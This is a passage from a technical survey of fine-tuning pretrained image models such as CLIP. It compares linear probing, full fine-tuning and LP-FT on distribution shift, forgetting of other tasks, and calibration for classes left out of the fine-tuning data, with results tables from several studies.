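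Boursier and Flammarion propose training the head much faster than the features throughout. In the limit, the head is always the best one for the current features, and each unit turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its size. The small spare unit therefore aligns with the missing feature before the large pretrained units move noticeably. They prove that this method recovers the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension $d$, regardless of the number $m$ of features pretraining had found. Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch would take at least on the order of $md$ examples. The proof requires the features to be at right angles and $d$ to be well above $m^2$. In the simulation, this method and a penalty on moving the hidden weights both beat LP-FT, although they needed many more epochs.

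The one available comparison on real images gave the opposite result. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues tried a higher learning rate for the head and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and LP-FT did better than both. Their network had been pretrained on unlabelled images from ImageNet, the source of Living-17, so it probably had few features left to learn.

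## Linear probing and full fine-tuning compared on shifted data

According to the linear theory, linear probing should beat full fine-tuning on OOD data if the pretrained features are good and the OOD images differ a lot from the training images. Kumar and colleagues tested this with deep networks on ten distribution shifts, and linear probing did better on average. In other experiments, linear probing has mostly done better on OOD data with CLIP models, but full fine-tuning has often done better with models pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

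### Ten distribution shifts

The six ID datasets were CIFAR-10, Living-17, the DomainNet sketches, the North American images of FMoW, ImageNet and Entity-30. Entity-30 has about 140,000 training images in 30 broad categories, such as fruit and insect, with different subtypes in training and test. ImageNet had four OOD test sets, and CIFAR-10 had two, STL and CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.1 is a small new test set collected by closely following CIFAR-10's procedure.

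The pretrained models suited their tasks, as the theory requires. The experiments on CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30 started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using MoCo-v2, a method that trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. The FMoW experiments used a MoCo model pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, and the DomainNet and ImageNet experiments used CLIP models.

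For full fine-tuning and LP-FT, the team tried six learning rates and used ID validation accuracy to choose the rate and the stopping point. They chose the strength of the penalty on the linear probe's weights the same way, and used no OOD images for any of these choices. They ran every setting three times, except on ImageNet, where they tried three learning rates once each.

Average ID accuracy was 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. The OOD results were much further apart.

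| OOD test set | Pretrained model | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | MoCo-v2 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | CLIP | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | MoCo (satellite) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Four ImageNet variants, average | CLIP | 48.1% | 58.1% | about 60.6% |
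| All ten test sets, average | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which both closely resemble their in-distribution datasets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, full fine-tuning scored about 18 percentage points lower than linear probing.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning was on average 12.9 pp behind linear probing on the five test sets with a CLIP model, but only 0.9 pp behind on the five with a MoCo model, or about 3.6 pp if CIFAR-10.1 is left out. These averages cover different datasets, but the team also ran Living-17 with CLIP models. The gap there was 4.4 pp with MoCo-v2, 6.1 pp with CLIP ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and 11.3 pp with a CLIP ResNet-50. LP-FT recovered most of the gap in both CLIP runs but stayed about 1.5 pp below linear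 probing.

DomainNet has the largest gap in the table, but this gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because full fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on the ID sketches, where there was no distribution shift (84.5% against 89.4%). The training set has only about 20,000 images, which may be why.

The evidence for LP-FT is strongest on STL. Kumar and colleagues compared two checkpoints with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, 97.2%, and found that the LP-FT model scored 90.2% on STL while the fully fine-tuned one scored 81.8%. Better CIFAR-10 accuracy therefore does not explain the gap. The ImageNet comparison is less controlled because the second stage of LP-FT used a tenth of the learning rates tried for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images while LP-FT did not, but full fine-tuning did worse without these alterations.

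### Tests of the explanation

The theorem covers every moment of training, so a better stopping point should not let full fine-tuning catch up with linear probing. Kumar and colleagues checked this by using the OOD data itself to choose the settings for both methods. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing. On STL the gap shrank to 0.6 pp, and on FMoW full fine-tuning overtook linear probing, 40.2% to 37.1%. The prediction therefore held on average and on most of the test sets, but not on all of them.

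They also examined cases where each of the theory's two conditions fails. To get weaker features, they used a checkpoint from MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the method, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Full fine-tuning then beat linear probing on Living-17's OOD images as well as its ID ones, with 71% against 66%. CIFAR-10.1, which was already in the comparison, has only a small shift, and full fine-tuning won there by almost 10 pp.

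These results fit the theory, but they also show that it is hard to apply in advance, because nobody has a measure of "good features" that reliably predicts which method will do better before both have run. The linear probe's ID accuracy doesn't reliably predict this. It was 92% with MoCo-v1 on Living-17, where full fine-tuning did better on OOD images, but it was also 92% on CIFAR-10, where linear probing did better on STL. It was only 49% on FMoW, where linear probing did better under the original protocol.

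If changes to the features cause the damage, other ways of limiting those changes should also help. On Living-17, using a tenfold learning rate for the head raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalising movement away from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. Side-tuning, which freezes the pretrained network and trains a second network whose features are added to the first, reached 81.0% but lost 1.6 pp of ID accuracy. LP-FT had higher OOD accuracy than all three, at 82.6%.

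### How far the features move

Kumar and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between each validation image's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, ID | Full fine-tuning, OOD | OOD as a share of ID | LP-FT, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% | 0.0011 |
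| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% | 0.0003 |
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 77% | 0.0019 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% | 0.0057 |

As expected, ID features moved further than OOD features on three of the four datasets, but the differences are small. In the linear model, features in directions outside the training span do not move at all. Real OOD images combine directions inside and outside that span. A brown bear, for example, shares most of its appearance with the black bears in the training set, so its features should move a good deal. But if the shared part accounts for 89% of the movement, the linear theorem describes only the remainder. On FMoW, the OOD features moved further than the ID features, and full fine-tuning still scored 4.6 pp below linear probing.

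Distance is also an incomplete test of distortion. If fine-tuning shifted the features of every image by the same large vector, all the distances would be equally large, but a single head could compensate for the shift by changing its constant terms. The theory depends on ID and OOD features no longer fitting the same head, which an average distance cannot show.

On CIFAR-10, LP-FT and full fine-tuning reached almost the same ID accuracy, 97.5% and 97.3%, but the ID features moved about 30 times less under LP-FT. Most of the movement in full fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for learning the task. LP-FT's better starting head partly explains the difference, and its gentler second stage may also contribute.

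### Fine-tuning CLIP from its zero-shot head

A random starting head is central to the theory, so starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead is a useful check. Wortsman and colleagues did this when they fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the large model whose losses on ImageNet-Sketch introduced this subject. They also trained a linear head on the model's frozen features.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Trained linear head | Full fine-tuning |
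|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Full fine-tuning still ended 4.0 pp below the trained linear head on the shifted sets, so a random head cannot be the whole cause of the loss, though it may well make the loss worse. On the four ImageNet variants that both teams tested, the gap was 4.0 pp here and 10.1 pp in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, who started from a random head. The two teams used different CLIP models and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

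The theory can still be defended, because the zero-shot head is not well aligned either. On the same frozen features, it scores 8.6 pp lower on ImageNet than a trained head, so full fine-tuning still has plenty of error to remove by changing the features. Ren and colleagues' account centres on this remaining error. Running LP-FT on the same large model would show how much of the 4.0 pp loss a fully trained head can prevent.

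The linear head's results are a harder problem for the theory. Its features are frozen, so training has not distorted them, yet the head is less accurate than the zero-shot head on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. On the other four sets it lost 2.4 pp on average, compared with 7.6 pp for full fine-tuning, so almost a third of the loss occurred without any change to the features. On the sketches, the share was more than two-thirds. A head fitted to ImageNet photographs gives weight to whatever separates the classes in photographs, and some of that does not carry over to drawings and sculptures.

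### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked models during training instead of comparing them only at the end. They used several pretrained networks, mostly large ResNets that Google had trained on up to 300 million labelled images. They fine-tuned these on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on shifted data after every epoch. Effective robustness rose until midway through fine-tuning, then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights had little effective robustness at any stage.

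ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell, as happened to CLIP on ImageNet-V2. This loss is milder than on the other four shifted sets in the CLIP table, where accuracy itself fell. At the peak, the best of the ImageNet models correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 of these images and found no pattern.

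The same rise and fall appeared whether the whole network or only the last layer was trained. Training only the last layer leaves the features unchanged, so feature distortion cannot be necessary for the pattern. The CLIP figures lead to the same conclusion. Measured against Recht and colleagues' approximate line for ImageNet-V2, the trained linear head has an effective robustness of only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the zero-shot model. On this small shift, freezing the features preserved hardly more of the zero-shot model's robustness than full fine-tuning did.

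They also tested whether maintaining accuracy on the pretraining task would preserve robustness on the fine-tuning task. When a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, a technique called a replay buffer, kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than it did without the replay buffer.

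### Models pretrained on labelled images

The largest comparison gives more support to full fine-tuning. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues plotted the networks' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. On some pairs, including all those from DomainNet, the two rose together. On others, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, all the networks failed on the OOD data, or the points showed no clear pattern. Higher ID accuracy never went with systematically lower OOD accuracy, and they conclude that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy.

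The plots include only fully fine-tuned networks. They show that when one of these networks is more accurate than another on ID data, it is usually at least as accurate on OOD data. Linear probing could still beat both on OOD data, so the plots don't contradict a trade-off in which full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on ID data but worse on OOD data.

Wenzel and colleagues' direct comparison of the two methods is harder to reconcile with the ten-shift result. With the full training sets, updating the whole network was better on most tasks. With only ten training images per class, training the head alone was better on 40% of the tasks, and its advantage was clearest on OOD data. The most likely explanation for the conflict is the pretraining. Kumar and colleagues chose a CLIP model for DomainNet because ImageNet pretraining does not give good features for sketches and clip art,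 and they did not expect linear probing to win without good features. Wenzel and colleagues used only ImageNet models, including on DomainNet.

A newer experiment had a similar result. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images, fine-tuned it on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Linear probing had the lowest peak OOD accuracy of seven methods, 61% on average, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. Using peak accuracy means choosing the stopping point on OOD data. When the features came from CLIP, full fine-tuning was still 20 pp behind linear probing on DomainNet even with the stopping point chosen this way.

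The absolute figures are puzzling, however. The architecture with the lowest average error in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments reached only about 30% on DomainNet's OOD styles, while Li and colleagues report 72% after training only on quick doodles. Unless a difference in classes or scoring explains the gap, their result is only weak evidence against linear probing.

### Shortcuts and other measures of safety

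Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated part of the ten-shift comparison with the same kinds of pretrained model. Linear probing again beat full fine-tuning on the OOD images of Living-17 (81.2% to 71.7%) and DomainNet (80.1% to 45.2%). Full fine-tuning did better on the two shifted sets for CIFAR-10, scoring 89.6% on STL and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.1, while linear probing scored 81.9% on both. Linear probing had led by 2.7 pp on STL in the earlier comparison, so that result did not hold under a second team's training settings.

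LP-FT did well again, but only with small learning rates and frozen batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals between layers. On Living-17 and DomainNet it barely changed the features, and on DomainNet its OOD accuracy was no better than linear probing's.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested the models on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, and on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. They measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the ability to flag images that belong to none of the classes. LP-FT had the best average rank overall, but on Living-17 it was the worst calibrated method, despite being the most accurate on OOD images. Its calibration error was 12.6%, against 8.8% for linear probing and 7.1% for full fine-tuning. Someone who relies on the model's confidence to decide when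 a human should check its answer might prefer one of the other methods.

They suggest that feature distortion is only part of the explanation and that simplicity bias also contributes. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the label, even when a more complex cue would hold up better elsewhere. To measure it, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit that usually matched its class, so birds usually came with a 2, for example. The picture always determined the correct label, but the digit was far easier to recognise. At test time they paired pictures from STL with random digits, so a model that relied on the digit would fail.

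| Training images where digit and picture match | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 84.2% | 18.2% |
| 99% | 78.6% | 36.3% | 78.1% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 77.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% | 10.6% |

When the digits still matched the STL pictures, full fine-tuning scored about 98% or more at every level. It had plainly shifted the features towards the digits and away from the pictures, even though the pretrained features were already good enough for a linear probe to reach almost 80% on the pictures. The linear theory includes no such shortcut. It assumes that one set of true weights is right for every input, so the damage comes from directions missing from the training data rather than from a cue present in them. Keeping the pretrained features helps in both cases, which makes the two mechanisms hard to tell apart on natural images.

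In this experiment, LP-FT beat linear probing only when 5% of the training pairs did not match. Those mismatched pairs provide some training signal for recognising the pictures better in the second stage. When every pair matches, that signal is absent, and further training makes the model rely a little more on the digit.

This led Trivedi and colleagues to change the probe instead of the fine-tuning stage. In one version, they penalised the probe if a small worst-case change to an image's features altered its prediction, and then fine-tuned as usual. This gave an average accuracy of 89.0% on the shifted CIFAR-10 sets, compared with 86.8% for ordinary LP-FT and 87.5% for full fine-tuning. It made almost no difference to OOD accuracy on Living-17 and DomainNet, where LP-FT changes the features very little.

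## Tests on tasks outside the fine-tuning data

The measured drop in accuracy on tasks outside the fine-tuning data depends heavily on whether the tester uses a zero-shot classifier or a newly trained linear probe. After Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT, its accuracy on RESISC45, another set of satellite images, fell by 28.4 percentage points with a zero-shot classifier but by only 2.2 points with a newly trained linear probe.

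### Zero-shot retention and ΔLP

Let $f_0$ be the pretrained feature extractor, $f$ the fine-tuned one, and $D$ a dataset that played no part in the fine-tuning. The two measures are

$$\text{retention} = 100\times\frac{A_{\mathrm{ZS}}(f,D)}{A_{\mathrm{ZS}}(f_0,D)}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{LP}} = A_{\mathrm{LP}}(f,D)-A_{\mathrm{LP}}(f_0,D)$$

where $A_{\mathrm{ZS}}$ is accuracy with the zero-shot classifier and $A_{\mathrm{LP}}$ is accuracy with a new linear probe trained on $D$. A negative ΔLP means concept forgetting.

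Suppose every lemon image has the feature vector $(1,0)$, every tennis ball image has $(0,1)$, and the text embeddings of "lemon" and "tennis ball" are also $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers in every image's feature vector but leaves the text embeddings unchanged, every image matches the wrong name, and zero-shot accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. A new probe trained on the swapped features still classifies every image correctly, because the lemons and the balls are as easy to separate as before.

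Zero-shot accuracy can also fall on the task used for fine-tuning. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied LP-FT to Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, probe accuracy on cars rose by 4.1 pp, but zero-shot accuracy on cars fell by 5.6 pp. The features had become better at separating the car models, but they had also adapted to the head that linear probing found, so they matched the text embeddings less well.

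Even without fine-tuning, the size of the text encoder alone can make zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy diverge. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared CLIP models pretrained with text encoders of different sizes. Beyond a certain size, zero-shot accuracy fell, most of all on fine-grained tasks, but linear-probe accuracy did not.

ΔLP can miss losses too. A probe needs labelled images, often thousands of them, so ΔLP can be zero even when the model has become worse at classifying images from typed class names alone. ΔLP is also insensitive when the pretrained probe is close to perfect. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the pretrained probe scores 98.7%. Fine-tuning on the house numbers of SVHN left that score unchanged but raised zero-shot accuracy on MNIST by 38.4 pp.

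Zero-shot accuracy understates the damage from fine-tuning on tasks that CLIP already did poorly on, because it has little room to fall. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, zero-shot accuracy on the German traffic signs of GTSRB fell by 6.4 pp, while the probe's accuracy fell by 8.4 pp. After fine-tuning on textures, zero-shot accuracy on house numbers rose by 0.3 pp, while the probe's accuracy fell by 3.3 pp.

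Researchers who fine-tune a model on several tasks in a row also have to decide when to test it. *TASSO* (2026) measures the largest fall in zero-shot accuracy on each task the model has not yet trained on, then averages these falls across tasks. This is stricter than testing only at the end, when training on a later task may have restored some of the accuracy lost while training on an earlier one.

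### Ten fine-tuning tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on CLIP ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer, after fine-tuning it on each of ten tasks with six methods. Ordinary full fine-tuning started from the zero-shot head, and LP-FT started from a trained probe. Two more methods repeated these with L2-SP, a penalty on moving the weights. The last two were versions of FLYP, which also trains the text encoder. Every run used a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 128 images, and lasted between 10 and 76 epochs.

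They then trained new probes on the other tasks and averaged ΔLP. The average covers eight tasks, except for the model fine-tuned on ImageNet, where it covers seven because they left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes ImageNet already contains. The zero-shot columns in the table below show averages of their results for individual pairs of tasks, which do not include ImageNet. All figures are in percentage points.

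| Fine-tuning task | ΔLP, full fine-tuning | ΔLP, LP-FT | Zero-shot change, full fine-tuning | Zero-shot change, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | −11.12 | −8.73 | −23.4 | −25.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −8.76 | −6.02 | −28.8 | −35.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −5.90 | −0.94 | −23.9 | −11.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite, 10 classes) | −5.72 | −3.75 | −14.9 | −10.8 |
| RESISC45 (satellite, 45 classes) | −3.79 | −2.27 | −10.7 | −4.8 |
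| DTD (textures) | −3.01 | −1.76 | −11.4 | −7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.60 | −0.81 | −13.9 | −10.4 |
| Stanford Cars | −1.56 | −0.63 | −4.8 | −3.2 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | | |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.96 | −0.11 | −8.6 | −4.6 |

Full fine-tuning lowered average probe accuracy on every task used, by 1 to 11 pp. Average zero-shot accuracy fell by at least twice as much, and by about nine times as much after fine-tuning on either CIFAR dataset. In those two cases, most of the zero-shot loss probably comes from misalignment with the text embeddings, since the features still separate the other classes almost as well as before. After fine-tuning on SVHN, both measures fell sharply. Probe accuracy dropped by 24.1 pp on CIFAR-100 and 18.4 pp on cars, which misalignment with the text embeddings can't explain.

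LP-FT had a smaller average ΔLP loss than full fine-tuning on all ten tasks, but it never eliminated the loss. Ren and colleagues' account of the error left after probing explains part of this. A linear probe on SVHN reaches only 65.5%, so the second stage of LP-FT still has a lot of error to reduce by changing the features. But the account fits MNIST poorly, because the probe there already reaches 98.7% and LP-FT still lost 6.0 pp on other tasks.

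The choice of measure can also reverse the comparison. After fine-tuning on the two digit datasets, LP-FT did better than full fine-tuning on ΔLP but worse on zero-shot accuracy. This is probably because LP-FT starts from a head that has already moved away from the text embeddings, so nothing in particular keeps the features aligned with them. In these two cases, LP-FT was the better choice for someone who plans to train new heads later, but slightly worse for someone who wants to keep using class names.

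Each figure comes from a single run per dataset and method, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The averages can also hide gains on individual datasets. Training on traffic signs (GTSRB) raised probe accuracy on house numbers (SVHN) by 16.8 pp, perhaps because many signs show speed limits. Excluding SVHN, the average ΔLP after GTSRB is −9.1, not −5.9. A gain on SVHN also explains why LP-FT, whose average falls from −0.94 to −3.7 without SVHN, appears to do so well after GTSRB.

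### Why narrow tasks cost more

Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered average linear-probe accuracy on other tasks by about a ninth as much as fine-tuning on SVHN. The amount of training cannot explain the smaller drop. Both runs lasted ten epochs, but ImageNet has far more images, so its run made about 100,000 weight updates, compared with fewer than 6,000 for SVHN. The missing CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results for ImageNet cannot explain it either, because SVHN's average change in linear-probe accuracy (ΔLP) is still −8.4 when they are left out.

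The number of classes isn't a sufficient explanation either, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten. A better predictor is how badly the pretrained model did on the new task. Full fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy by 65.6 pp on SVHN, 52.4 pp on EuroSAT and only 8.3 pp on CIFAR-10. Across the nine tasks with zero-shot figures, this gain and the average ΔLP loss have a rank correlation of about 0.85. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.) This fits Ren and colleagues' analysis of large starting errors, but nine tasks are too few to show much more than a pattern.

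The breadth of the fine-tuning data probably matters as well. When a model is fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, merging its features for sports cars and pickup trucks doesn't raise the training loss. ImageNet has a thousand classes of objects, animals and scenes. Many of the distinctions that other tasks need also help to lower the training loss on ImageNet, so removing them would reduce accuracy on ImageNet itself.

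MNIST is the best evidence in these results for this second explanation. CLIP's features already separate handwritten digits almost perfectly, so the feature extractor had almost nothing to learn, but LP-FT on MNIST did more damage than on any other task except SVHN. These ten datasets can't cleanly separate breadth from difficulty, because CLIP's zero-shot classifier is also weakest on most of the narrow tasks. Fine-tuning on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the number of updates held fixed, would be a more direct test.

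Similarity between tasks also affects the result, but it does not guarantee a gain. Fine-tuning on MNIST raised probe accuracy on SVHN by 11.4 pp, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised it on CIFAR-100 by 1.9 pp. However, fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45, even though both contain satellite images, while fine-tuning on RESISC45 raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 0.7 pp. RESISC45 has more classes than EuroSAT, which again suggests that broad training data do less harm.

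### Estimating the loss from unlabelled images

Both measures need labelled images from the other tasks, at least for testing. Xia looked for a warning sign that someone could compute during fine-tuning using only unlabelled images of the new task.

The 48 core runs fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on either EuroSAT or Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. Half used full fine-tuning and half used LoRA, which trains small additions to the frozen original weights. Each combination of dataset and method used four learning rates, from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and three random seeds. Training lasted six epochs on 1,600 images for EuroSAT or 1,480 for Pets. The text encoder stayed frozen, and the main outcome was zero-shot retention on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100.

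Xia finalised the analysis using these runs, then repeated it in 48 more runs on two held-out tasks, DTD and GTSRB, with 40 training images per class. For each task and method, the table gives the results at the learning rate with the best validation accuracy.

| Fine-tuning task | Method | Accuracy on that task | Retention, CIFAR-100 | Retention, Food-101 | Retention, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
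| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| Pets | LoRA | 89.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| DTD (held out) | Full fine-tuning | 71.8% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| DTD (held out) | LoRA | 71.2% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB (held out) | Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
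| GTSRB (held out) | LoRA | 80.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

On three of the four tasks, LoRA came within 2 percentage points of full fine-tuning's accuracy or beat it, and it kept far more of the model's zero-shot ability. The comparison on traffic signs is less fair because LoRA learned that task much less well. After full fine-tuning on traffic signs, CLIP classified only about 4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, down from 61.3%.

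A single retention figure can mislead because the loss varies across outcome datasets. The model fully fine-tuned on EuroSAT lost more than half of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only about a sixth on Food-101, a set of food photographs. The rows also don't rank the fine-tuning tasks by damage, because the learning rate selected for full fine-tuning was three times as high for Pets and GTSRB as for EuroSAT and DTD.

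The best warning sign was a measure of similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning, called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the pretrained features of the unlabelled images in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tuned features in the rows of $Y$, and subtract the average row from each. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

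The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every image with every other, so CKA is high when images that resembled each other before fine-tuning still do afterwards. It equals 1 if nothing has changed. Xia computed CKA for each of the network's 12 blocks on about 200 images and took the average.

Across the 48 core runs, CKA and retention on CIFAR-100 had a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was almost as high with CKA measured after the first of the six epochs, and it was 0.95 on the held-out tasks. Testing on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after one epoch predicted final retention only slightly better than CKA did, with a rank correlation of 0.967.

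CKA doesn't directly involve the text embeddings. If fine-tuning only rotated all the features together, CKA would stay at 1 while zero-shot accuracy collapsed, much as in the example of the lemons and the tennis balls. But CKA closely tracked retention, so the runs that lost the most zero-shot accuracy must also have changed how the images relate to one another. This is evidence that misalignment by a simple rotation isn't the whole explanation. Xia trained no probes on the other tasks, so the results don't show how much a fresh probe would have recovered.

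The study originally hypothesised that fine-tuning concentrates the network's attention on fewer parts of the image and that this accompanies forgetting. Whether attention concentrated or spread out depended on the task. It mostly spread out on EuroSAT, whose land-use classes show up as texture across the whole image, and became more concentrated on Pets, where a single animal decides the class. Xia correctly predicted from this that attention would spread on textures and concentrate on traffic signs. However, the change in attention was a poor warning sign of forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Full fine-tuning and LoRA changed attention by almost the same amount on EuroSAT (0.99% and 0.98%), but LoRA kept about twice as much of the CIFAR-100 accuracy.

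CKA may be less useful in practice than the figure of 0.96 suggests. The core runs include very low and very high learning rates, and full fine-tuning on EuroSAT kept anywhere from 3.7% to 55.0% of the original accuracy, which makes much of the ranking easy. A user would normally choose among runs with good validation accuracy. Among the EuroSAT runs within 2 percentage points of the best validation accuracy, choosing by CKA gave 50.1% retention, compared with an average of 41.2% for a random choice. Choosing by a simpler measure, the average change in direction of each image's embedding, gave 56.9%. The 48 runs cover only 16 different configurations, too few to show that CKA is better than this measure or than the size of the weight change.

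All of these runs used one family of models, short training and small training sets, and the Food-101 and ImageNet-R results are based on about 2,000 images each. The evidence is also correlational, so it supports using CKA to compare runs but doesn't show that forcing CKA to stay high would preserve zero-shot ability.

### Classes left out of the fine-tuning data

A model can also fail on classes it used to recognise because it scores them too low, even when its features are good. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a classifier is fine-tuned on only some of the many classes it already recognises. In a typical case, a network that has learned 1,000 ImageNet classes from photographs is fine-tuned on sketches of 500 of them. They examined how this affects its accuracy on sketches of the other 500, the absent classes.

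In one study, researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on half the classes of ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on the absent classes, those left out of fine-tuning, fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on average. To test the features separately from the classification head, the researchers averaged each class's features over some held-out images and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. With only absent classes to choose from, accuracy on this test rose from 40.3% to 61.9% after fine-tuning, so the feature extractor had improved even on classes it was not fine-tuned on.

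The damage was in the balance between the two groups of classes. The probability that the model gives to an absent class $c$ is the product of two factors:

$$p(c\mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{u\in U} e^{s_u}}{\sum_{k\in S\cup U} e^{s_k}}}_{\text{some absent class}}\times\underbrace{\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{u\in U} e^{s_u}}}_{\text{this one among them}}$$

where $s_k$ is the score of class $k$, $S$ is the set of classes in the fine-tuning data and $U$ the set of absent ones. Suppose the image shows a highway, the model has trained on forests and rivers, and highways and pastures are absent. With made-up scores of 8 for forest, 11 for river, 9 for highway and 5 for pasture, the second factor is 98%, so the model separates highways from pastures very well. But the first factor is only 12%, and the prediction is river.

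The training loss causes this imbalance. Absent classes are never the correct answer for a fine-tuning image, so every update pushes all their scores down. Mai and colleagues found that the head's weights for these classes move in nearly the same direction, which lowers their scores together and leaves the differences among them mostly intact.

The correction is to add a constant $\gamma$ to the score of every absent class:

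$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\;\big(s_k + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[k\in U]\big)$$

With $\gamma = 3$, "highway" scores 12, the highest score, so the model predicts it. If "pasture" had outscored "highway", no value of $\gamma$ would have helped. Too large a value would make the model label pictures of rivers as highways.

Choosing $\gamma$ is hard without images of the absent classes, so Mai and colleagues tried two methods. In the average-gap method, they use the fine-tuning images to measure how much higher the wrong fine-tuning classes score than the absent classes. In the mock-split method, they hide some of the fine-tuning classes, fine-tune on the rest and find the $\gamma$ that balances accuracy on the two groups. They also report the $\gamma$ that works best on the test data, which a real user would not have. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the fine-tuning classes, then on the absent classes.

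| Model | ImageNet-R and Sketch (ResNet-50) | Office-Home (ResNet-50) | Eight datasets (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5% / 23.8% | 61.8% / 65.5% | 59.3% / 57.4% |
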